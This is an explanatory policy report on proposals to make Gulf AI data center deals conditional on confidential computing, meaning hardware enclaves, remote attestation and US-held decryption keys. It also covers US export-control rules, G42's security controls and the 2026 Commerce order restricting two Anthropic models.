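# Proposals to Require Confidential Computing in Gulf and Other Foreign AI Data Center Deals

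## How confidential computing would protect an American model in a foreign data center

Confidential computing runs a program so that its data and code stay encrypted or isolated from whoever operates the machine. American companies are placing AI chips, and the models that run on them, in data centers owned and run by foreign, often state-linked companies, above all in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Some analysts and officials want Washington to approve these exports only if the models run inside hardware enclaves, the machines prove their state remotely before they receive anything secret, and the keys that decrypt the models stay in the United States.

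The three-part condition mainly protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company that trained it and outside any limits that company set. An ordinary cloud customer trusts the host, but the condition is meant for a host that might steal the weights and has physical access to the machines.

### Why the Gulf, and why Washington has a say

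Gulf governments court AI data centers as part of a long effort to move their economies away from oil, according to the law firm Crowell's *The Middle East's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security* (2025). In late 2024, Emirati strategists told visiting researchers, including staff of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that they want AI to supply 20 percent of the country's non-oil output by 2031. According to the think tank's report on the trip, *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, American firms are drawn by abundant energy, fast construction, and good connections to customers in the Middle East and the Global South. State investment funds add capital, and subsidies could cut building costs further. At home, the same firms can wait years for a grid connection, and some American counties have stopped approving data centers, as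 Brookings noted in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

Companies also have reasons to serve a model locally even where building is no cheaper. Inference, the use of finished weights to answer requests, is faster close to the user, whereas training, which produces the weights, can happen almost anywhere. Saudi law also requires businesses in the kingdom to store personal data there and allows transfers abroad only under specific conditions and with approval. A Saudi hospital that wants to run patient records through an American model may therefore need the model to be hosted in the kingdom.

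War has reduced the Gulf's advantage. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the region. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in Just Security, put the pre-war time to connect a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE at about 22 months, compared with two years in the United States. It estimated that a six-month delay, a ten percent rise in non-IT construction costs and a modest yearly premium for war insurance would probably push returns in the UAE below those in the United States. Satellite images suggest that work on the largest Emirati campus is continuing.

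Washington has a say in foreign data centers because it controls exports of the chips they use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, can require a license for shipments of advanced AI chips to a given country and attach conditions to it. Such conditions have had effects. Under American pressure, G42, the state-linked Emirati company at the center of the UAE's plans, reportedly removed Huawei equipment from its data centers. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that every Emirati and Saudi recipient of advanced chips should face clear conditions.

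Washington has less control over model weights than over hardware. A January 2025 rule added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, and BIS officials had instructions not to enforce it, as Thompson Hine reported in *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). So a condition on how a model runs abroad has to be attached to the hardware.

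In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a favored group of destinations, which removed part of the license requirement. Just Security interpreted the change as giving G42 near-unfettered access, without the security conditions on earlier shipments. Law firms stressed the limits that remain. Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), described chip access as limited to approved entities, and Skadden, in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), noted that companies in the UAE must ask BIS for a place on the approved list. That approval would now be the obvious place to attach the three-part condition to an Emirati company. The July rule left out Saudi Arabia, so the condition would still be attached to the license there.

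### Four risks, and the one that enclaves address

Confidential computing would not stop someone from pulling the chips out of the racks and selling them to a buyer to whom BIS would refuse a license. The person running a chip can leave confidential computing off, and a smuggled chip will run any freely available model without it. Brookings notes that standalone graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while much larger devices such as the Cerebras WSE-3 are far harder to steal. To address smuggling, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended in May 2026 location verification, a technical check that an exported chip is where its license says it is, and tighter controls on high-bandwidth memory (CNAS 2026).

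Barred parties can use chips remotely, as when a Chinese company rents time on hardware that stays in Abu Dhabi. For years BIS advised that renting out computing power was not an export. An interim rule of November 2026 now requires a license when a data center anywhere gives companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power, as WilmerHale explained in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Compliance depends on data centers knowing their customers. Enclaves do not help with this and could get in the way, since an operator that cannot see into a customer's workload cannot tell what the customer is training, though it can still check who is paying.

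Enclaves address the risk that a model's weights will be stolen, and they can also protect users' prompts. CSIS warned that hosting weights abroad raises the chance of theft, especially where the data center's security is weak. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 security experts, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described attackers moving weight files out through the main network, the management network or covert channels. It also said the files' size helps the defender, because nobody can memorize terabytes of data and it is hard to move that much unnoticed.

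A model could be stolen by the host operator (the company that runs the data center) or the host state (the government in whose territory it stands). In G42's case these are not really separate parties, because its chair is also the UAE's national security adviser. CSIS cited press reports that DarkMatter, a state-controlled Emirati firm, took part in years of covert hacking and surveillance, and that G42 absorbed much of it after a scandal in 2019. None of this is evidence that G42 would steal a model. When the CSIS group toured a data center that G42 runs with Microsoft, company representatives said its controls matched normal American commercial practice, and the visitors found nothing to contradict this. The group left open whether commercial-grade controls in either country would hold against a state.

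Enclaves would only partly protect an American model if the host state misused or seized the data center. Brookings points to local laws that can compel a company to disclose data or alter its operations, and to the leverage a government gains once expensive infrastructure is built in its territory. An operator that has only encrypted data can hand over nothing else when ordered to disclose it, which is why the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists protection from subpoenas as a benefit. A government that seized the building would get encrypted files and working chips, and it could run its own models on those chips the next day. Encryption also doesn't prevent power cuts or drone attacks.

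### Enclaves, attestation and key custody

The fullest public account of how the components work together is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It starts from the fact that processors need unencrypted weights, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for models of this size. A data center in Abu Dhabi would therefore have to hold the weights unencrypted somewhere, and the design problem is to make that place as small and as isolated as possible.

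An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor or GPU. The hardware blocks even the operating system from reading the enclave's memory and disables the debugging tools that would let an administrator watch the program run. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the chip and the software it is running, which someone elsewhere checks. Key custody refers to who holds the keys that decrypt the model's weights, and under whose law.

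Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to run the key service. A cloud provider's built-in service is the most convenient, but the provider has physical access to it and could bypass the policies that guard it. Running it on a machine that belongs to the model owner (the company whose weights are hosted) removes that problem, but the owner must then build and defend the service itself. The service can also run inside the enclave that serves the model. They conclude that if anyone but the model owner controls the key service, with only software policies to protect it, there is no longer a guarantee that the host cannot read the weights. This is the technical case for the third part of the condition. Keeping the service on American soil, as the condition requires, adds a further protection, since an Emirati ministry can give orders to G42 but has no such power over a server in Virginia.

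There is a tension here with the best-known security standard for weights, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It sets out five security levels. The top two, meant for models that a capable state might try to steal, call for a key generated and stored inside an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret this as, in effect, the third of their options. Applying it literally in Abu Dhabi would put the key on the host operator's premises. A keyserver running in an enclave in the United States might come close to satisfying both demands, though the serving machine would still need a working key of its own.

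### A model served from Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American lab wants to answer requests on servers that an Emirati company owns and runs. The steps below follow the white paper's reference design, with the keyserver in the United States.

Before sending the weights abroad, the laboratory encrypts them with a random key, the weights key, and encrypts that key with a master key held on the American keyserver. It then sends the encrypted weights and the encrypted weights key to storage in Abu Dhabi, where the host operator can copy them and keep the copies for decades in the hope that someone breaks the cipher or leaks the master key. This also removes the protection that IAPS saw in the size of the weights. The host operator already has the terabytes of encrypted weights on its disks, so it only needs to steal a key, and a key for AES-256, a standard cipher, is 32 bytes long.

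Then the server starts. The host operator's staff switch it on, and the host operator's software loads the enclave program, whose job is to fetch, decrypt and run the model. The program contains no secrets, so the host operator can read all of it. As the machine boots, the hardware measures each piece of software before running it. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. The hardware keeps a running value and updates it at every stage:

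new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order. The host operator can still load a doctored program that writes the weights to a disk, but doing so produces a different final value.

Next the hardware signs a report containing the measurements and a public key that the enclave has just generated. The matching private key exists only in the enclave's memory. The report leaves the building over the host operator's network, where staff can read, delay or discard it, but any change invalidates the signature. If they resend an old, genuine report, they can't read the reply, because the private key needed to decrypt it was lost when the earlier enclave shut down.

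A verifier in the United States checks that the report's signature traces back to the chip maker, that the measurements match software the laboratory has approved, and that debugging tools are off. It can also check that the laboratory expects that chip to be at that site. If everything matches, the keyserver recovers the weights key with its master key, encrypts it with the public key from the report, and sends it back. The host operator sees only a short encrypted message.

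The master key stays in the United States, and so does the decision to release the weights key. The weights key itself goes to Abu Dhabi every time a server starts, in a form that only the attested enclave can open. Saying that "the keys stay in the United States" is therefore slightly imprecise.

The enclave then opens the message and decrypts the weights. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to its memory chips, so an administrator with full rights over the operating system can read only ciphertext. But the memory chips and their wiring sit on a circuit board in the host operator's building, where a technician can unplug a memory module or fit a device between it and the processor. The physical attacks that researchers published in 2025 exploited this access to the memory hardware.

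The weights still have to reach the GPU over a connection that the host operator can also access. If the GPU has its own enclave, the processor's enclave can encrypt the weights again before sending them, or the keyserver can release the weights key directly to the GPU so that the processor passes on only ciphertext. Without a GPU enclave, the weights cross the connection unencrypted, an approach that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight". Large models also run across many GPUs, and the white paper does not analyze the links between them. Current products vary in how well they protect these paths.

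Once the model is running, the user's own software can encrypt each prompt for the enclave, so that the host operator learns little more than its size and timing. In a simpler design, the service provider decrypts the prompt before forwarding it, so the host operator could read every prompt even though the weights remain protected. A license condition that covered only weights would allow the simpler design.

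The host operator can cut the power at any time, but restarting a server requires a new report and a new release of the weights key. The laboratory, or a government that can give it orders, can therefore shut the site out by withholding the key. This has less effect on a server that is already running, which keeps its copy until it stops, unless the laboratory wrote the approved program to check in at intervals. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the keyserver offline by default and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt.

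The condition has three parts because each fails without the others. If an American keyserver releases keys to an ordinary server, the host operator can read them in that server's memory. Without attestation, the keyserver cannot distinguish a real enclave from an imitation. And if the host operator holds the master key, it can ignore the attestation report and decrypt its copy of the weights on any computer.

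### What has to be trusted

With these protections in place, the laboratory no longer depends on the host operator's administrators to behave well, but it does depend on several other things.

The protection depends first on the chip maker, whose design must isolate the enclave, and on nobody having tampered with the hardware between the factory and the rack. It also depends on the secrecy of the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker who extracted one of these keys would need to forge only one report, describing the approved software and containing the attacker's own public key, to receive the key to the model weights. They could then decrypt the stored weights on a machine with no enclave. If the verifier accepts any genuine chip of the right type, the extracted signing key could come from a chip that was never in Abu Dhabi.

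The verifier and keyserver must also be secure, and locating them in the United States does not guarantee that. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over an administrator's account at the model owner and edits the policy on a cloud key service to give himself permission to decrypt. A verifier that checks signatures carelessly would let a malicious program pass as the approved one.

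Attestation establishes that a particular program is running, not that the program is safe. The host operator controls everything the enclave receives, so a bug in how the program reads its input could let the operator take over the program from outside. If the laboratory fixes a flaw but forgets to remove the flawed version from the verifier's list of approved software, the host operator can load a saved copy of that version, receive the weights key and use the flaw to get the weights out. To address doubts about the software's origin, the white paper proposes that several parties audit the source code, build the program independently and compare the results bit by bit.

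The remaining risk is physical access to the data center. The white paper adopts the position of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that aims to reduce the platform operator's access until attacking that way is not "economically or logically viable". A state may be able to afford an attack that is too expensive for a criminal. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), an Anthropic post that presented the design as early research, said that encrypted memory guards against some physical attacks, but that the features for sharing such memory with an AI chip were not yet well established. For the time being, Anthropic would therefore rely on its compute providers for security at the data center and in the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers. In Abu Dhabi, the compute provider could be G42.

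## The 2025 AI Diffusion Framework and the rules that followed it

If a laboratory must rely on a data center's operator for physical security, the US government's requirements for that operator matter. The most detailed ones it has published are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the January 2025 rule that created the export control on model weights. BIS does not enforce the rule, but it remains the best public record of how American officials wanted a foreign data center to protect a powerful model. The rule does not mention confidential computing.

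### The control on closed weights

BIS used the amount of computation spent on training to identify the most capable models without testing each one. The rule covers closed models, those whose weights have not been published, if training took 10^26 operations or more. Sending such weights to any country requires a license. BIS presumes it will refuse the license if the recipient or its parent company is headquartered outside the United States and 18 favored destinations, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not among the 18.

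BIS justified this strictness by pointing out that theft cannot be undone, and it judged the risk from "even one case of diversion" to be extreme.

The control on model weights exempts any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best model with published weights, so it covers fewer closed models as open ones improve. It requires the same license for models that foreign companies train on chips subject to American export rules. It adds no restrictions on remote use, so a customer in Riyadh could send prompts to a controlled model in Virginia without anyone applying for a license.

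BIS also accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. A company headquartered in the United States or a favored destination could therefore send controlled weights to its own operations almost anywhere without a license if the facility met the security requirements in three paragraphs of an annex, Supplement No. 10. Microsoft, for example, could have placed a controlled model in a data center it ran in Abu Dhabi, while G42 would have needed a license that BIS expected to deny.

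The Framework dealt with the untrusted host mainly by keeping controlled weights away from it, which may explain why BIS wrote so little about protecting weights from the operator of the machines. But for companies with the special status described below, the supplement permits storage in facilities "owned or operated" by a firm from a favored country. Read literally, this would let an American company store the weights on servers it operated in a building owned by an Emirati company.

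### Validated End Users

Suppliers can ship controlled items to a company with Validated End User (VEU) status without seeking a license for each shipment. BIS opened the program to data centers in 2024, and the Framework split it in two.

Universal status was for companies from the United States and the 18 favored destinations. One approval let them build in any country outside Macau and the arms-embargoed group, which includes China, within limits on how much of their computing power could be abroad. National status was for companies from other countries outside that group, and it covered one country at a time. G42 would have had to apply for national status, and the supplement made eligibility depend on an arrangement between the U.S. and UAE governments.

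Gulf companies had a strong reason to apply for national status. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of their combined computing power. Through 2027, ordinary licenses for an entire country outside the favored group could add up to 790 million TPP, or up to twice that if its government gave Washington security assurances. A single company with national status could install about 5.1 billion TPP in that country by 2027, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirmed that those chips would not count against the country's share.

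The owner of the chips had to apply, and if a different company operated them, that company needed its own status. If another firm supplied the guards or network security, BIS could ask that firm for written assurances. National applicants also had to list their customers and explain how they could show that the chips had not left the country, for instance by using ping times to nearby secure servers. A signal takes time to travel, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. After approval, national applicants would report to BIS twice a year and undergo on-site reviews.

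### What Supplement No. 10 demands

Validated companies must follow the 19 paragraphs of conditions in BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. Paragraphs 14 (baseline security), 15 (cybersecurity) and 18 (personnel) also apply to any facility that stores controlled weights under the license exception.

BIS adopted parts of a Defense Department construction standard for the building. It banned windows in the server core and required either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. It also required the operator to have procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, along with hardware and software that can "detect and defeat tampering". BIS did not specify how well that hardware has to resist tampering, or which attackers it has to withstand.

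The cybersecurity rules require operators to meet NIST 800-53, the government's catalog of security controls, at the FedRAMP High level, plus nine further controls. FedRAMP High is the strictest tier for cloud services that federal agencies buy. Operators must treat the weights as information for which a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a high impact. An accredited outside assessor certifies compliance every year, and the operator makes the certificate available to BIS. Operators must also follow a National Security Agency information sheet on deploying AI systems.

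Before the chips arrive, the operator and the chip provider must agree on a shipping plan with a documented chain of custody and anti-tampering measures. The operator must inspect the goods on receipt and report any theft or tampering to BIS within 30 days. It must also show that it no longer depends on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. At the end of the chips' life, it must wipe and dispose of them in a way that others can verify.

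The personnel rules require the operator to vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems, exclude former employees of Chinese government, military or intelligence bodies, look more closely at anyone who has worked for a Chinese company, and run a program to detect insider threats. Under the ownership rules, BIS checks for control or influence by Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

Both sets of rules are aimed at Chinese agents inside a foreign company. An Emirati engineer who once worked in Emirati intelligence would not be automatically excluded, and the ownership paragraph does not screen for the Emirati state's hold over G42. The insider program could in principle catch a technician copying weights for his own government, but the company running the program would itself answer to that government.

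### The narrow interface

BIS wrote its most specific technical rules for the weights themselves. An operator must keep controlled weights on dedicated devices that no other organization uses. It must also review every interface that gives direct or indirect access to the weights, determine the output rate each one needs for its legitimate purpose, and cap output at that rate. If an attacker could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less at the permitted rate, the operator may offer access only through "a narrow, well-defined API", such as one for inference or fine-tuning. An API is a fixed set of requests that outside software may make.

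The arithmetic for a model whose weights take up one terabyte is simple:

10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds in six months ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

Any interface with a higher cap than this would need the narrow API. At about four bytes per token (a word or piece of a word), the threshold is roughly 16,000 tokens a second, which a busy chat service could exceed. The threshold is higher for larger models because they take longer to steal.

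This is a sensible defense against a hacker who has to get the weights out through the network, and it uses the weights' size as IAPS recommended. It does little to stop the host operator, who sets and monitors the cap and owns the equipment that enforces it. Someone who removes a disk or attaches a probe to a memory module bypasses the API.

If "every interface" included the wiring between a processor and its memory, a cap low enough to make theft take six months would also stop the model from running, because the processor has to read the weights across that wiring repeatedly. Only encrypting the weights on that wiring would keep someone with physical access to the machine from using them, and BIS did not ask for that.

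### Encryption, attestation and keys

The supplement does not contain the words "enclave", "encryption" or "confidential computing", and it does not mention cryptographic keys or remote attestation of the machines. The word "attested" appears once, referring to the outside assessor's yearly certificate.

The supplement required some encryption by reference to NIST 800-53, which contains controls for encrypting stored and transmitted data and for managing keys. A compliant operator would therefore have encrypted the weights on its disks. But nothing in the supplement would have stopped the operator from keeping the keys on the same site, or required it to keep the weights encrypted in memory while the model ran. An operator could have passed every audit while its own administrators were able to read the weights.

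The importance of this omission depends on who runs the site. If Microsoft operates the data center, the paragraphs on guards, vetting and tampering apply to a company that wants to keep thieves out. Under the proposals to let a state-linked Gulf company host American weights, the same paragraphs would put security in the hands of a company that might itself steal the weights. Anyone who uses Supplement No. 10 as the template for a Gulf license would therefore have to add all three parts of the condition.

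### The rescission and the rule's legal standing

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. The paragraphs on baseline security, cybersecurity and personnel had a later deadline, January 15, 2026, so BIS abandoned them eight months before any data center had to meet them.

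The announcement was a press release, which does not amend a federal regulation. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described it as the start of a rescission, with a formal Federal Register notice still to come. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) noted that BIS also planned a replacement but gave no timeline or details.

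The formal notice does not seem to have followed. A copy of the export regulations checked for updates through August 26, 2026 still contains Supplement No. 10 in full. As of July 21, 2026, the Federal Register's entry for the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule (2025) had an empty field for later actions on the rule. The empty field is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the published text.

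The Framework is thus still formally a regulation, but BIS does not apply it. In practice, BIS licenses chips under the older rules, which depend on the destination's country group. Its July 2026 rule on the UAE makes sense only under those older rules, since moving a country into a better group achieves little if the top chips need a license for every destination.

An exporter who ignores the control on model weights breaches the published rule and relies on an instruction to enforcement staff not to enforce it, which a later head of BIS could withdraw without writing a new rule. BIS could end this uncertainty quickly by repealing the rule, presumably without the usual notice and comment, because the statute under which it issued the Framework exempts it from that process.

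### Promotion, a draft rule and new guidance

The policy that followed put more weight on selling American AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order. The program has the Commerce Department invite groups of companies to propose packages of chips, models and applications for foreign buyers. The packages must include measures to secure the models, which the companies propose themselves. A package could include a condition about enclaves or just a promise of ordinary commercial security. The program does not replace export licensing.

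In March 2026, news organizations reported on a draft global chip rule that would tie large orders to "security guarantees". That phrase could mean anything from a pledge not to resell chips to a requirement for remote attestation, so the wording alone is no reason to think the drafters had confidential computing in mind.

Federal guidance has moved a little closer to confidential computing. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the federal standards agency, analyzes threats to AI data centers and gaps in their security, and makes basic recommendations. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft calls for end-to-end encryption, strict access control, monitoring of the tokens that enter and leave a model, and sometimes physical disconnection from other networks. Unlike Supplement No. 10, it mentions encryption explicitly.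 However, end-to-end encryption usually protects data in transit, and the draft is guidance that is not tied to a license.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Commerce next used its powers directly on AI models, with almost no warning. On Friday, June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic would need a license before giving the models to any foreign person anywhere, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg News report based on a copy of the letter. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic publicly confirmed the order and said it covered the company's own foreign employees, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

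Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic believed that officials had learned how to bypass the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from performing certain cybersecurity tasks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying system, but Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted. The company called the finding narrow and the response disproportionate. It could not separate foreign users from Americans on short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

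On June 26, a second letter from Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff, from the restrictions on Mythos 5 only. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), a legal analysis, identified the two grounds Commerce cited. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license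 where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter.

The analysis found two things new in Commerce's June 2026 action. Commerce treated a model as an item under its export rules, and it treated giving someone access to a model as an export, even if a foreign customer only typed a prompt. The second is a sharp change from the Framework, in which BIS regulated where the weights were but not remote access.

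### What lever exists over weights hosted abroad

BIS does not currently enforce any rule that requires a license for closed weights as a class, so an American laboratory hosting a model in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh faces no general requirement to encrypt it, attest the machines or keep the keys in the United States. That leaves the conditions Washington can attach to chip exports, which bind the exporter and the host operator. BIS can enforce them by withholding the next shipment, but that threat weakens once the host has all the chips it wants.

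The June letter showed that Commerce can also regulate the model owner. Commerce could tell a laboratory by letter that it needs a license before sending weights to a given country, and it could make enclaves, attestation and American-held keys conditions of that license. Such a letter would probably be easier to defend legally than the June letter, because sending a file to a server in Abu Dhabi is much more like an ordinary export than answering a prompt is. Commerce would still have to argue that hosting the weights there creates an unacceptable risk of diversion to a hostile military's intelligence service, or rely on its power over emerging technologies.

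Such a letter applies to one company at a time, so a competitor could carry on hosting without the same protections. It comes without public comment or a published technical standard, and the Anthropic episode suggests that its requirements can end as quickly as they began. A Gulf buyer planning a data center over several years could not tell from it what Washington will require.

The lever also works only as well as the laboratory's control over the model. Anthropic could obey the June order within hours because it could turn off access itself. If a foreign host had held both the weights and the keys to them, Anthropic could have done little more than stop sending updates, and the host could have kept the model running. An American key service would restore the laboratory's control at the next restart, but not over a copy of the weights that the host operator had already extracted from the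 machine's memory.

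## The UAE and Saudi chip approvals and their security terms

The Commerce Department attached unpublished security conditions to its licenses for advanced chips for Gulf companies. Outsiders know about the conditions mainly from the buyers and a few reporters. The largest Emirati buyer, G42, no longer needs a license.

### Microsoft, G42 and the assurance agreement

G42 began cutting its Chinese ties before it had many American chips. It sold its holdings in Chinese firms in November 2023 and ended other business with them, according to Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024). During 2024 Washington approved a sale of Nvidia chips to the company, including a sizable order of H100s, but this became public only in September.

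In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Microsoft describes as binding. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which wrote it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

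Microsoft (2025) later explained that the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and customer identity checks. Microsoft also took comments on the draft from members of both parties in Congress. It has described the subjects of the agreement but not the clauses or the consequences if G42 breaks one. The contract gives Microsoft a legal claim against G42, while the Commerce Department's direct control over G42 came from the export license.

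Microsoft also has its own chips in the UAE. Under the Biden administration, it obtained licenses for the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip that the industry uses as a unit of computing power. In September 2025, it received licenses for another 60,400 A100 equivalents, supplied as much newer GB300s, under "updated and stringent technology safeguards" that it did not describe. Microsoft uses these chips to offer customers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. The weights of closed American models are therefore probably already in the UAE, but in data centers operated by an American company. The three-part condition (enclaves, remote attestation and American-held keys) is for the harder case in which G42 runs the site.

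### What is public about the Regulated Technology Environment

G42's Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) is the set of controls it uses to run export-controlled American chips. Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's cloud unit Core42, said at the Aspen Security Forum that the assurance agreement led to the RTE's design and that the American government and Microsoft both heavily influenced it, The National reported. He told The National in October 2024 that Core42 spent eight to 12 months preparing the RTE before its first Nvidia deployment.

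The best account of security at G42's data centers comes from people who spoke to Semafor in 2024. They said G42 physically secures its new data centers and uses only Western hardware in them. It removed Chinese parts from its older ones, including unused parts. The computing equipment is physically separate from the security cameras, cooling and other building systems, so an intruder who takes over a cooling controller cannot reach the servers that way. G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and it does not let Chinese nationals work at the sites.

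G42 also monitors changes in computing load, which might show that a customer is training a model large enough to concern the U.S. government. It could still do this if customers' programs ran in enclaves, since encryption hides a program's contents but not how heavily the chips are being used.

G42 lists physical and logical access controls, personnel screening and authorization, continuous monitoring and logging, and segregation of the regulated equipment. It says these align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the catalog that the Diffusion Framework also used. The Framework was stricter because it required yearly certification by an outside assessor.

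Semafor reported that G42 had hired Defense Department contractors to attack its defenses and look for weaknesses. None of these accounts includes an auditor's findings, so outsiders can tell what kinds of controls G42 has but not how well they work.

In February 2026 G42 announced an addition to the RTE, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). The company said it planned to build a framework that would verify the location and physical control of its American chips and give continuous evidence of who was using them and for what. It also planned "cryptographic mechanisms" to track computing use across its clusters, with "token-level tracking". G42 did not explain what it meant by "token", which could be a unit of text that a model processes or a digital credential attached to a job.

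Jacob Helberg, an American undersecretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented" in the confidence it gave American policymakers that nobody could divert or misuse the clusters, The Circuit reported. That benefit was still hypothetical, because G42 had announced only an intention, not a working system.

### Enclaves, attestation and keys in the RTE

G42's public description of the RTE does not mention enclaves, remote attestation of the machines, or who holds the keys that decrypt a customer's model. Semafor reported that the computing part of the data centers uses encryption meeting FIPS 140-2, a federal standard for cryptographic modules. Using such a module does not establish that a model's weights stay encrypted in memory while the model runs, or who holds the keys.

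The planned tracking system may come closer to attestation. It would use many of the same mechanisms if the chips signed their own reports and someone in the United States checked them, but G42 has not described the system in enough detail to tell whether it works this way. A report that a chip is in Abu Dhabi and doing authorized work would still not meet the condition, because the model owner needs to know that the host cannot read the weights.

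G42 has experience with confidential computing, but gained it for a different purpose. It invested heavily in software that runs on top of Microsoft's Confidential Computing technology, so that Emirati customers could use Azure while their data stayed encrypted even if an American court ordered Microsoft to hand it over. A separate Core42 product, *Signature Private Cloud*, offers governments computing for secret workloads, with the encryption keys managed locally. Neither product is the RTE. Both suggest that G42 understands key custody well and has so far sold it as a way to keep foreigners, including Americans, from accessing customers' data.

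The public parts of the RTE mostly address the diversion of chips to China and their use by Chinese customers. Al Kaissi described it as having a physical element that deals with the risk of diversion and a logical element that governs access to the systems. G42 has a strong interest in making these controls work, because it could lose its supply of chips in a smuggling scandal. The controls may protect less well against theft of model weights by the host, because G42 hires the guards and keeps the logs, and a technician acting on orders from the Emirati government might not trip any alarms.

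Commerce could have required enclaves in a confidential license condition without outsiders knowing. But G42 has advertised its security for two years as part of its case for more chips, so it would have had good reason to mention enclaves.

### The campus and the November 2025 approvals

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a campus with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It makes up a fifth of the planned campus, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*, and American companies will use and resell the computing power from a facility that belongs to G42. This is close to the arrangement the three-part condition is meant to cover, in which American tenants, potentially with their own models, use an Emirati company's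 building.

Getting the chips took longer than the announcement suggested. In October 2025 Washington approved exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle and reportedly left G42 out. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) quoted a G42 spokesperson as saying that the company's security frameworks offered "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse". Semafor noted that G42 had few upgrades left to offer because its protocols already met industry standards. Enclaves with American-held keys would have been an upgrade, though perhaps an unattractive one to a company that wanted to own and control its computing.

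On November 19, 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department authorized sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, the AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. A Reuters report in Business Recorder estimated the value of 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion. Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said only that the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. That wording leaves open whether Commerce and the companies had settled the details by then.

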